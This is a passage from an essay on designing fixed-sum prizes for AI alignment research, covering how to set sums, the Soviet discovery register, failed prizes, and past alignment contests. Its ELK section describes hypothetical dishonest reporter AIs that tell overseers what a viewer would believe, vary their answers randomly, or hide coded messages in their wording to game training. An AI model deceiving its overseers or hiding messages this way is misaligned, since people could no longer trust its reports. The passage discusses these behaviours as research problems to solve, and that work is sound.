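By the first definition, the RLHF paper ranks far ahead because it changed how companies train their models. The new insight affects a few research teams, so it ranks just above *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and earns the lower prize. By the second definition, the RLHF paper ranks last because its method relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. The new insight prevents a serious mistake but solves a narrower problem than *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* posed, so it ranks a little below that report and earns the middle prize.

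The new insight ranks between the two papers under both definitions, but the order of the papers is reversed. If the funder had named them as anchors without defining importance, each judge would have had to choose a definition. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority, and three judges care most about influence while two care most about supervision. The panel would award $100,000. Replacing one of the three with a judge who cared most about supervision would raise the prize to $1 million.

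## Setting the sums and keeping the promise

Definitions and anchors determine which tier an insight reaches, but the funder must still set a sum for each tier. It can base the sum on the insight's value to society, the cost of producing it, or the smallest payment that would change a researcher's plans. These approaches can give sums that differ by a factor of thousands.

### Value, cost and the smallest sum that changes a plan

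Suppose an insight would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a million, and the funder puts the loss from such a catastrophe at $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The insight is then worth $100 million. Trying to find it costs $80,000 in a researcher's time and computing. Her university would cover that cost whatever problem she worked on, and she would switch to this one for an expected gain of $10,000.

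Most attempts fail, so the prize has to be larger than either of the two smaller figures. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the prize has to be $800,000 to cover the cost of all ten, or $100,000 to give this researcher her expected $10,000. An engineer who would give up $500,000 in pay from an AI company would need $5 million at the same odds. Someone who would do the work anyway needs nothing. A schedule offers all of them the same sum, so it will overpay some people and offer others too little to persuade them to do the work.

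Medicine has some real figures for what discoveries are worth, because investors put prices on drugs. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) estimates a drug's value from the jump in its maker's market value when regulators approve it. If investors had already given the drug an 80% chance of approval, the jump reflects only the remaining 20% of its value, so a jump of $400 million implies a drug worth $2 billion. For drugs from smaller firms, the average value at approval was $2.16 billion. The expected cost of developing one, as estimated at the start, was $38 million.

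Most of that 57-fold gap comes from failure and delay. Only 6.6% of the smaller firms' candidates win approval, so each success costs about $580 million. At the start of development, after allowing for failures and years of waiting, the average candidate is worth $88 million, just over twice its cost. A funder who mistook the $38 million cost of one candidate for the price of a new drug, and offered that as a prize, would attract nobody. The values here are market values, so they leave out health benefits to society that firms can't charge for.

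Setting prizes by cost can also give very different relative amounts from setting them by value. Aryal and colleagues estimate that a small firm's drug for a rare disease is worth about five times as much at approval as one for inflammation, but costs nearly a hundred times as much to develop ($389 million against $4 million). The time needed for conceptual research probably varies at least as much, since one good idea may take a weekend and another ten years.

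### Why the best prize may be less than the full value

Paying researchers the full value of an insight seems efficient, because they would then weigh the whole benefit to society against their own effort. Tideman and Mecherikunnel (2021), in *Optimal Taxation of Assets*, treat how much to pay as a question about taxing wages. The value of an innovation corresponds to a worker's earnings, the prize to her take-home pay, and the public's share to the tax.

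They would pay an innovator the full value up to something like three times her costs, to allow for failed attempts. Beyond that point the prize should rise by only a share of each extra dollar of value:

share = *aeg* / (1 − *w* + *aeg*).

Here *e* measures how strongly the supply of innovations responds to prizes, and *a* describes how unequal innovations are in value and is lower when a few are worth far more than the rest. The other two terms are moral weights for how much an extra dollar matters when it goes to the most successful innovators (*w*) or to the public that benefits (*g*), compared with an average person.

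Suppose *a* is 1.5, *w* is 0.5 and *g* is 1. If *e* is 0.5, the prize should rise by 60 cents for each extra dollar of value. If researchers hardly respond to money and *e* is only 0.1, it should rise by 23 cents, because most of a larger prize would go to people who would have done the work for less. It should rise by the full dollar only if a dollar for a successful innovator matters as much as a dollar for anyone else.

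Nobody has measured *e* for alignment research. The threefold allowance is a rough guess, and it covers failures only for projects with at least a one-in-three chance of success. The researcher in the example above has a one-in-ten chance, so she would need a tenfold allowance.

A private funder has a simpler reason to pay less than full value. It can't recover any of the $100 million that society gains, and with $50 million to spend it couldn't buy one such insight at that price. If $1 million would prompt the same work, it could buy fifty. Aryal and colleagues similarly conclude that a government buying the rights to new drugs, so that anyone can make them, would expect to spend less by making a fixed take-it-or-leave-it offer than by paying each drug's social value.

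### What the promise is worth to a researcher

A researcher deciding whether to start work can multiply her chance of reaching each tier by the payment and add up the results. Here is the calculation for the specimen schedule, with invented chances:

| Tier | Chance | Payment | Chance × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Middle | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Upper | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
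| Total | 26% | | $170,000 |

She then has to allow for the delay and for the risk that the funder won't pay:

value today = total × *c* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ,

where *c* is the chance that the funder pays, *r* is her yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years she waits. If judges take five years, she discounts at 10% a year and she gives the funder an 80% chance of paying, the $170,000 shrinks to about $84,000. Half the value has gone before she has done any work.

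If the project costs her $80,000, it is only just worth starting. It is no longer worth starting if she lowers her estimate of the chance of payment from 80% to 75%. The same is true if she halves her estimate of the chance of reaching the top tier, from 1% to 0.5%, because the project's expected value then falls to about $60,000. More than half of the expected value depends on this second estimate, and she can't know such a small chance to within a factor of two.

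The formula also shows what a funder gains by being trustworthy. Raising the chance of payment from 80% to 95% makes the schedule as attractive as increasing every prize by 19%. Legal fees and an independent trustee will usually cost much less than increasing the prizes. Delaney therefore advises donors to set up a prize through a reputable funding vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

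Funders who pick the sums by judgement face a problem that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students products including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

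The digits strongly affected the answers, even though they had nothing to do with the products. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth would pay about $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth about $56. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

In another experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. The students then named the lowest real payments they would accept for listening to the noise for different lengths of time. Those asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The irrelevant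 first number had set the level of their prices, and each student had then kept later prices consistent with their first price.

Later attempts to repeat these results have found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that random numbers had little influence on the prices people named for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the experiment with the noise and found a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. The original figures probably overstate how easily people are swayed. But someone pricing an alignment insight, unlike someone pricing a keyboard, has no familiar shop prices to use as a guide.

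A prize schedule can have the same pattern. In the specimen schedule, each prize is ten times the one below it, and that rule would look just as principled if the lowest prize were $20,000 or $500,000. An arbitrary first figure would therefore set the level of every tier.

The funder can guard against this by having two people set the level without seeing each other's figures. One could start from the budget and the expected number of winners, and the other from what suitable researchers earn and how often they succeed. If their figures differ by a factor of ten, the funder learns that its estimate is very uncertain.

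It could also start low and raise the sums if too few good entries arrive. Researchers who expect an increase may hold back finished work, but only if the sums grow faster than their discount rate. Someone who discounts at 10% a year gains nothing by waiting for a prize that rises by 5% a year.

A 2026 proposal for spending new AI philanthropy would have experts set the prices. A funder would spend a few million dollars drawing up a long list of outcomes that would make AI safer, and alignment researchers would then value each one. Each researcher could be given play money to divide among the outcomes. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would work out which outcomes a prize could buy. The proposal's illustrative prices include $1.2 billion for automating a method of tracing how a neural network computes its answers, and $80 million for a one-hour meeting between a safety researcher and the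 president.

Play money would show that the experts value the first outcome 15 times as highly as the second, but not whether the prices should be $1.2 billion and $80 million or $12 million and $800,000. The funder would have to set the overall level some other way. Experts who hoped to compete for the prizes would also have a reason to favour their own specialities. Aryal and colleagues address a related problem in their plan for buying drugs by suggesting that the government buy only a small, random fraction. If investors knew that it would buy every drug, share prices would reflect the expected payment instead of the drug's value. A prize funder could similarly ask for valuations from people who have agreed not to enter.

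A reader of the proposal objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success. The proposal's author replied that trusted judges could use a looser rubric for the hard cases, though building that trust would take time.

### The Soviet register of discoveries

For more than thirty years, the Soviet Union ran a state scheme that rewarded scientific discoveries. The law set only a maximum payment, although the scheme is often remembered as paying fixed sums.

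The government created a committee for inventions and discoveries in 1955, which registered its first discovery on 26 June 1957, according to *О научных открытиях российских ученых* (2021), a history from Russia's patent institute, FIPS. That discovery was Nikolai Kabanov's finding that when radio waves bounce off the upper atmosphere and hit the ground, some of their energy returns to the transmitter. The register dated it to 1947, so the committee could recognise work that was already ten years old.

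At first, a discovery had to be a previously unknown law, property or phenomenon of the material world. A new statute in 1973 also required it to bring about "fundamental changes in the standard of knowledge" (English translation in WIPO, 1974). The statute excluded social science, archaeology and mineral finds.

The committee had three months to check an application. It then sent the claim to an academy of sciences, a university or a leading institute, which had another three months to report on whether there was a discovery and how important it was. The committee could register a discovery only if the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed. The committee then published a short statement of the discovery, and anyone could challenge it within a year. If nobody did, the discoverer received a diploma and a payment of up to 5,000 roubles, or about three years of an average Soviet wage. The committee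 chose the amount, and the statute gave no rule for choosing it.

The same statute contained a much more exact schedule for humbler ideas. A worker who suggested a way to save money at a factory earned a payment that depended on the first year's savings:

| Annual savings in roubles | Payment |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 17% of savings, at least 10 roubles |
| 100 to 500 | 7% plus 10 roubles |
| 500 to 1,000 | 5% plus 20 roubles |
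| 1,000 to 5,000 | 3% plus 40 roubles |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 2% plus 90 roubles |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 1% plus 590 roubles |
| Over 100,000 | 0.5% plus 1,090 roubles, at most 5,000 roubles |

The added amounts keep the payment from jumping at the boundary between bands. Savings of 5,000 roubles, for example, earn 190 roubles under either of the two rules that could apply. This works because an accountant can measure savings to the rouble. Nobody could measure the value of a discovery, so the same officials set a maximum award and let the committee decide the amount. The maximum was 5,000 roubles, the same as for suggestions, so discovering a fundamental law of nature could earn no more than a suggestion that saved a factory 782,000 roubles a year.

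Three sources give figures implying that the committee turned away at least 95% of claims. FIPS counts 403 registered discoveries from more than 12,000 applications between 1957 and 1991, a success rate of about 3%. *Registration and Protection of Rights to Scientific Discoveries* (Omorov, 2023) reports that each year, apparently in the 1980s, the committee received more than a thousand applications, accepted 150 to 200 for review and registered 10 to 17. *Let There Be More Discoveries*, an article in *Pravda* in October 1970 by two committee officials, Tsaregorodtsev and Konyushaya, reported more than 9,000 applications and 91 registered discoveries so far. The last two sources' application counts are hard to reconcile with the FIPS total of only a little above 12,000.

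Many of the rejected applications were for new machines, refined calculations of planetary orbits or unproved hypotheses. Plenty of good scientists never applied. Tsaregorodtsev and Konyushaya complained about an institute for the study of terrestrial magnetism that published about 150 works a year but had not submitted a single discovery in more than ten years. Its scientists seem to have thought publication was recognition enough. The officials wanted to stop requiring students to publish before defending a dissertation, because early publication let foreign firms use Soviet ideas for free. An alignment funder wants ideas to spread, so discouraging early publication would be a bad side effect of a prize.

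The register also omitted great work by people who were rewarded for other discoveries. FIPS lists registered discoveries by four Soviet winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and none is the work that won the prize. Landau won for theories of condensed matter, especially liquid helium, but his registered discovery concerns a magnetic effect in certain crystals. Most of the Nobel-winning work was older than the register, although Kabanov's case shows that age alone didn't rule a discovery out.

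Its best-known mistake was registering the discovery of polywater, a supposed new, denser form of water. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin was studying water at a technological institute in Kostroma, as Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) recounts. He and the eminent chemist Boris Deryagin came to believe that water vapour could condense into this new form. In 1968 the committee sent their claim to the Academy's chemists, who still hadn't reviewed it two years later. The committee then turned to Ukrainian chemists and other organisations, which fully endorsed the claim, and registered the discovery in May 1970. Tsaregorodtsev and Konyushaya presented the case as an example of reviewers delaying recognition of an important discovery.

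By 1973 Deryagin had accepted that the strange properties came from impurities. A one-year period for challenges, like the one in the 1973 statute, would have ended two years too early to catch the mistake. The committee had also looked for new reviewers when the first ones didn't answer, which is risky because anyone who keeps asking will eventually find a panel that agrees.

Legal scholars have doubted that a better statute would have helped. *Problems of Recognition of Scientific Discovery as Object of Intellectual Property* concludes that nobody can define "scientific discovery" clearly enough for the law to protect it. Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Mongolia had similar registers, according to Omorov, but a 1978 treaty to create an international one never came into force. None of these histories estimates how the payments affected Soviet research, so the register is much better evidence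 about judging discoveries than about encouraging them.

### Paying from a limited budget

The Soviet committee could control its spending by registering fewer discoveries or paying less for each. A funder with a fixed schedule has promised to pay everyone who qualifies, without knowing how many people will.

Suppose a funder has $50 million a year for the specimen schedule. It expects 50 winners in the lower tier, 15 in the middle and two in the upper, which would cost $40 million. If AI systems make the lower two tiers so much easier to reach that each has ten times as many winners, the cost rises to $220 million.

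The funder could cap the number of prizes in each tier. But if the lower tier were capped at fifty, the fifty-first good idea would earn nothing, and researchers would rush out weak versions of their work before the cap was reached. Alternatively, all the winners could share a fixed pot, which would fully protect the funder's budget but mean that the prizes were no longer fixed sums. With $50 million to cover claims of $220 million, each winner would receive 23 cents on the dollar, and a promise that was worth $84,000 to a researcher would be worth about $19,000. Researchers couldn't know their share when they started, because it would depend on how many other people won.

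It seems better to give each tier its own budget, so that many small claims can't use up the money for large ones. The funder should probably also be able to lower the sums for future work, but only after, say, a year's notice, so that researchers who are nearly finished still get the old amount.

OpenAI showed in October 2026 how many results could arrive at once. It posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

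If each of the 372 problems had earned only the lowest prize in the specimen schedule, OpenAI could have claimed $37.2 million in a day, nearly all of the funder's planned spending for the year. Judging the 722 manuscripts, at one expert day each, would also have taken one person about three years. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*), which leaves roughly 400 for people to read. A computer could confirm that the other proofs were correct, but not whether anybody needed them.

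When solutions become this cheap, the three ways of setting a price give different results. A solution may be as useful to society as ever, but it costs far less to produce, and hardly anyone needs a large prize to produce it. Its counterfactual value also falls, because rivals could soon get the same answer. Payments based on counterfactual value therefore fall as AI improves, provided the judges apply the rule, while a list of prizes for named problems doesn't adjust in this way.

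The funder can also treat everything one method produced as a single claim, or ask each entrant to submit only their best few insights. A refundable entry fee like the Royal Agricultural Society's would discourage careless entries, but the forfeited fees shouldn't go to the judges. After the Soviet Union broke up, a non-governmental academy in Russia took over the registration of discoveries and charged applicants for the examination. It also began to certify hypotheses and ideas, and Omorov notes that it had a financial interest in the system.

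### A fund that collapsed

The Future Fund's $1.5 million prizes for changing its mind about AI show that a funder can fail before it awards the prizes it has promised. The contest opened on 23 September 2022. On 10 November the fund's whole staff resigned, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX, the exchange that the fund's money came from, filed for bankruptcy the next day, six weeks before entries were due.

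Even a careful entrant would have had little reason to expect this in September. FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges in the world, and the fund had already committed well over $100 million to other projects. The contest's detailed rules and outside panel of forecasters protected entrants against unfair judging, but not against the funder being unable to pay.

FTX's new managers even tried to recover donations FTX had already made, so they could repay the people it owed. Effective Ventures, a charity that had received grants from the Future Fund, agreed to return about $27 million. A winner who had spent the prize on two years of research could have been asked to return money they no longer had.

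### The XPRIZE that nobody won

The alignment community also tells a story about an XPRIZE that changed its rules halfway through and then withheld its grand prize. The contest, XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, began in December 2020. Entrants had to make substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet that matched the original in taste, texture and nutrition and did less harm to the environment.

The total purse was $15 million. According to XPRIZE's *FAQ*, $7 million of it would go to the most innovative and practical solution that met the requirements. Teams in second and third place would receive $2 million and $1 million "according to the Judging Panel's discretion".

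In the summer of 2022 the XPRIZE organisers told the semi-finalists that the main sponsor, an Abu Dhabi government technology agency called ASPIRE, would now have 90 days to make the first offer whenever anyone wanted to invest in a team. After protests the organisers narrowed the rule that September, but ASPIRE kept a right to match other offers. In *Multiple semi-finalists ‘regretfully’ withdraw from XPRIZE competition following mid-contest rule change*, Watson (2023) quotes a company that made its money by licensing its technology. The company said the rule also covered commercial licences, so it would have had to offer the sponsor first refusal every time it found a customer.

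By January 2023 only 20 of the 31 semi-finalists remained. The Spoon's *XPRIZE Announces Finalists for $15M Competition to Develop More Sustainable Protein* reports that those who left included some of the industry's best-known companies. The new condition was a particular problem for firms that needed to raise money quickly, so it removed many of the strongest competitors.

Six teams took part in the final in Abu Dhabi in July 2024. On 11 October XPRIZE (2024) announced that the teams "came close" but that none had won the grand prize. It had awarded $3 million at earlier stages. The statement ended with a note that the judges had "sole and absolute discretion to declare or not declare winners".

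The finalists were furious, and four of them said in a joint statement that, under the rules, the three highest scorers would win if they passed every pass/fail test, and that all four had passed. One of the judges, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, replied that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant said that the public guidelines contained no minimum score. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand* reports both sides, along with one insider's guess that the sponsor hadn't found any of the products worth investing in. The insider offered no evidence, but the sponsor had first claim on the entrants' shares, which was bound to raise such suspicions.

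XPRIZE was probably within its rights, since the small print gave the judges that discretion. But the contestants had planned around the scoring rules. One told AgFunderNews that the team had based its spending on its chance of winning under the original rules. Another said that teams had made their products less marketable to meet the criteria, for example by raising the protein content even though that worsened the taste. By keeping the money, the organisers lost the trust of the people they had wanted to encourage, as the commissioners did when they refused Harrison the full longitude reward.

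### Making the promise hold

Courts will sometimes enforce a public promise. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show it was sincere. The English Court of Appeal made the company pay Louisa Carlill, who only had to show that she had followed the instructions and fallen ill. A court can do much less for a researcher if the rules give the judges absolute discretion over the prize.

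A prize funder would do well to put the money in escrow, with an independent trustee who may release it only to winners. No deposit can cover an unlimited number of winners, so the funder should publish the total and report what remains. The money should also come from a donor who is plainly solvent, because creditors can sometimes recover what a failing company gave away.

Prizes appeal to donors with fast-growing investments partly because the donors can pay later, but escrow requires them to set the money aside now. If $50 million would grow by 20% a year in the donor's hands but by 4% in safe government bonds, putting it in bonds would leave $61 million after five years instead of $124 million. The donor could put their shares in escrow instead, but the prizes are promised in dollars, and shares in an AI company might lose most of their value in the same year that winners claimed their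 prizes. Depositing shares worth two or three times the promised total would give researchers reasonable protection and still let the donor keep most of the growth.

The funder should also freeze the rules. A researcher could register the start of a project with the trustee and have a right to the rules and sums in force on that day for perhaps five years. Since the funder couldn't fix a bad rule for projects already registered, it should look for loopholes before it opens the prize. One commenter on the 2026 debate about AI philanthropy suggested reserving 5 to 10% of a prize budget for people who show how entrants could game the measure of success.

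Fixed rules are of little use if they let the judges refuse every entry. The schedule should state any minimum standard and require the judges to award each insight the prize for the highest tier whose conditions it meets. The funder should have no power to dismiss judges during their term, and neither the funder nor the judges should have a financial interest in the entries. The Soviet committee is a poor model because it decided whether something was a discovery, set the payment, paid it and heard objections to its own refusals.

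Appeals should go to people who took no part in the original decision. To keep anyone from seeking a friendlier panel, the rules could allow each claim one appeal and have the trustee choose the new judges by lot from a list the funder published at the start.

However, only disappointed entrants will appeal. If judges place ten insights a tier too low and ten a tier too high, appeals may correct the low placements but not the high ones, and the average payment will rise. The Soviet statute allowed a year for public challenges before payment, which is a useful way to address this problem. A prize funder could adopt the same rule and pay a modest reward to anyone who shows that an insight is wrong, copied or less important than the judges believed.

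## How alignment contests have judged ideas

Funders have run contests for alignment ideas since 2017. None was a complete fixed-schedule prize, but between them they included most of its parts, and several organisers publicly discussed their decisions with entrants. Entries were judged against each other in some contests and against a standard in others.

| Contest | Offer | How an entry won | Entries | Paid |
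|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize (2017–2019) | $5,000 for the first round, more later | The judges liked it best | 40, 37, 12 and 10 | $60,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize (2022) | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | It survived every published counterexample | 197 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–2023) | Up to $100,000 | Judges rated it among the best | 118 | About $66,000 |
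| ALTER prize (2022–2023) | $50,000 | It had the top score, with at least 12 points out of 16 | 1 | Nothing |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | Six prizes, $225,000 in total | It did most to inform the judges' thinking | 135 | $225,000 |

### Picking the best entries of each round

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Christiano funded the $5,000 prize, which was for novel ideas about alignment published in November and December 2017. Entries could be any length and cover almost any part of the subject. The judging would be subjective, and Christiano would have the final say.

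One reader suggested linking to existing articles that would have made the shortlist, as anchors for entrants, and choosing varied ones so that the entries wouldn't all be alike. Another reader pointed out that entrants had a reason to post late, because posting early gave rivals something to build on.

*Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the organisers received more than 40 entries and, after reading them, tripled the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. They gave $5,000 to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who had classified the ways in which pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal can fail, and $2,000 to each of five others. Because the entrants had already finished their work, the extra $10,000 could at most have encouraged people to enter the next round.

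Each award came with a sentence or two of explanation. John Maxwell won $2,000 because the organisers liked the philosophical ideas that came with his proposal, though they weren't fans of the proposal overall. Before the second round closed, Garrabrant couldn't decide which of four posts to enter, and the judges accepted all four as one entry. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave him $4,000 for a group of posts, calling each a small step forward and the whole a sizeable contribution. Judging related posts together removes a weakness of the specimen schedule, which rewarded people for publishing one idea as nine.

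The later rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries, by LessWrong's count. Entries fell even though the average prize money per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth. Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, each won in three of the four rounds, and some readers said they had lost interest because the winners' work was too polished to compete with or came from people who would have done it anyway.

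In *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) awarded a final $20,000 and ended the prize because participation had slowed. In the discussion, Slepnev said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that the prize lacked the prestige to make up for this. He thought ten times the money might bring growth but would mostly attract bad entries. The main burden of the prize was the time it took, and he hadn't enjoyed working on a project that wasn't growing.

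Several readers thought the organisers had stopped too early. One wanted prize organisers to commit to keeping their prizes going, but these organisers had never committed to more than one round ahead. Another reader proposed a continuous prize that would pay whenever an entry reached a certain quality, often enough for a productive researcher to live on. That would have been close to a fixed-schedule prize with a single tier. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize, but a reader who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

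### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

The $5,000 first prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can end up with the wrong aims. The award started an argument about what the money was for. A reader objected that the paper was already in progress and just happened to come out during the contest. If the prize was supposed to stimulate work that wouldn't otherwise happen, it hadn't done so in this case.

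Christiano replied that he wanted people who do high-quality alignment work to have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would only mean that he kept the money instead of a researcher getting it. Such a rule would also be hard to apply, because every winner would need to make it look as though the prize had made a difference.

Others supported him for different reasons. One thought the prize was meant to raise the prestige of useful alignment work, which required people to trust that usefulness decided the winners. Another wanted to reward entrants whom the prize had motivated, but couldn't see how to do it without strange side effects. The objector accepted this but thought any reasonable line would clearly exclude a long paper already under way. An organiser asked how the rules might draw that line and was advised not to try, because people exploit explicit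 rules.

Christiano was right that it would be hard to enforce a rule of paying only for work that wouldn't have happened without the prize. If two researchers wrote equally good papers and only one would have given up without the prize, the money would go to whoever told the more convincing story about giving up. His reply is less convincing as a defence of the $5,000 award to Hutter and Everitt. Both worked at the same university, and Everitt also worked at Google DeepMind, so the money was unlikely to affect whether either could afford to work on alignment. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money.

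The prize did change some people's work. Garrabrant's winning post had sat in his drafts for months, about 20% written, and he said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Finishing it also got him writing in public. Kosoy, who was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, said that without the prize she would probably have written her essay explaining her research programme much later or not at all. The essay won $7,500 in the third round, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised it as much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic.

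Winners may overstate a prize's effects, and nobody surveyed the other entrants. But even if only one in four of the 17 awards paid for work that wouldn't otherwise exist, each extra piece of work would have cost about $14,000, roughly the size of a small research grant.

The reader who wanted a continuous prize proposed a simpler way to favour people who needed the money. The organisers would subtract from the prize any salary or grant the researcher had already received for the same work, so a researcher with an $80,000 grant who won $100,000 would get $20,000. They would need pay records instead of guesses about motives. But most salaried academics would have little to gain by entering, so the same reader also wanted a separate prize to bring the field prestige.

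### Judging a proposal by its counterexamples

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, ran a contest with a much more definite standard. Entrants had to propose solutions to the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), the report about an AI system guarding a diamond.

In the report's example, one AI system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that faithfully translates the predictor's internal state will get those cases right, but so will one that answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give different answers only when a thief has fooled the camera.

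The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the search for a solution as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible situation in which that training would produce the dishonest reporter. Under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new counterexample defeated it. A proposal that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if ARC needed a new idea to break it.

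Some entrants noticed that an honest reporter's answers depend on what really happened, while a dishonest reporter gives the same answers whenever the video looks the same. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but a dishonest reporter could vary its answers at random. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these proposals earned only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

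Others suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with a task. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its wording. ARC thought that such codes would essentially always be available, so a proposal that a code could defeat also earned $1,000. Some entrants countered this by removing the information carried by the wording and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC could defeat these proposals only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in facts nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. These proposals won full prizes because this was a substantial extra assumption about the world.

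Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first half of the contest. The idea under his name in the results starts with a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Eventually he does it between two frames, so the camera doesn't record him placing the screen. The dishonest reporter's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the thief has barely changed what he does. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly, but an honest reporter would have to reverse its answer.

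Under this standard, ARC still had to judge which assumptions were substantial and when a counterexample was really new. It described one counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as an old one, and said it was a little ambiguous whether to give a prize. Most of the proposals concerned had extra components that required a more complicated counterexample anyway. An entrant could therefore win by making a proposal more complicated, even if that didn't make it more promising.

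By mid-January, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight people who shared $70,000. The contest eventually received 197 proposals, and the center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for $274,000 in all. Nobody won $50,000. The average payment per proposal fell from about $2,300 for the first 30 to about $1,200 for the other 167.

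Later entrants may have had weaker ideas, but the rules also let ARC make winning harder during the contest. Once ARC posted a new counterexample, every later proposal had to handle it, so an idea that won in January could have lost in February. ARC also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It apologised for its mistakes but said it didn't have time to correct them.

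ARC found some new tricks, perspectives and counterexamples in the entries, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. People also converged on the same ideas more than it had expected. In its results, ARC listed 16 people or teams under the strategy of making the reporter useful to another AI system. If ARC had paid for counterfactual value, each of those proposals would have earned very little, since 15 others had much the same idea. But one of ARC's main aims was to support people while they learned the problem.

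Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals. He wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment, but he had come to understand the report well enough to criticise its details.

Later research shows little sign of having built on the winning proposals. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its paper on the presumption of independence, it called that problem central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is roughly the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. None of the main strategies in the contest results addressed it. The contest seems to have been more useful for finding people and teaching them a method. Jacob Hilton, who won twice in the first half, later joined ARC, and another entrant said most of the value had come from seeing how ARC proposed ideas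 and then broke them.

### Known and anonymous judges

AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program that learns to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every game level may still run to the right when the coin is elsewhere. The second was the shutdown problem, which is how to ensure that people can turn off a powerful AI system. The contest's main aim was to find newcomers with a talent for alignment research, and it asked for proposals of about 500 words.

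The official rules first posted for the contest scored how well people explained an idea more than how important it was. They gave up to 25 points for understanding the problem, 50 for explaining how the proposal helped and 25 for explaining its limitations. An essay needed 85 points to reach the senior judges, so someone who had an excellent idea but missed its limitations entirely would fall short with at most 75.

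A reader noticed that these rules differed from the contest's website on the word limit, the deadline and the number of entries allowed. The organisers said they had posted an old version by mistake and that entrants should generally trust the website. The error put entrants who had read the posted rules carefully at a disadvantage.

The sharpest complaint was about the four senior judges, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. A machine learning researcher skimmed their publications and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. The researcher warned that it would look to outsiders as though the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a senior scientist willing to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected the judging to be fair but thought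 that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from one small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers.

The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought seriously about these two problems. Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares had led a foundational one on the shutdown problem. The organisers preferred precise criteria in principle but didn't think anyone had defined the problems well enough to make that possible. They also weren't trying to attract established researchers. The first critic remained unconvinced and predicted that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react badly.

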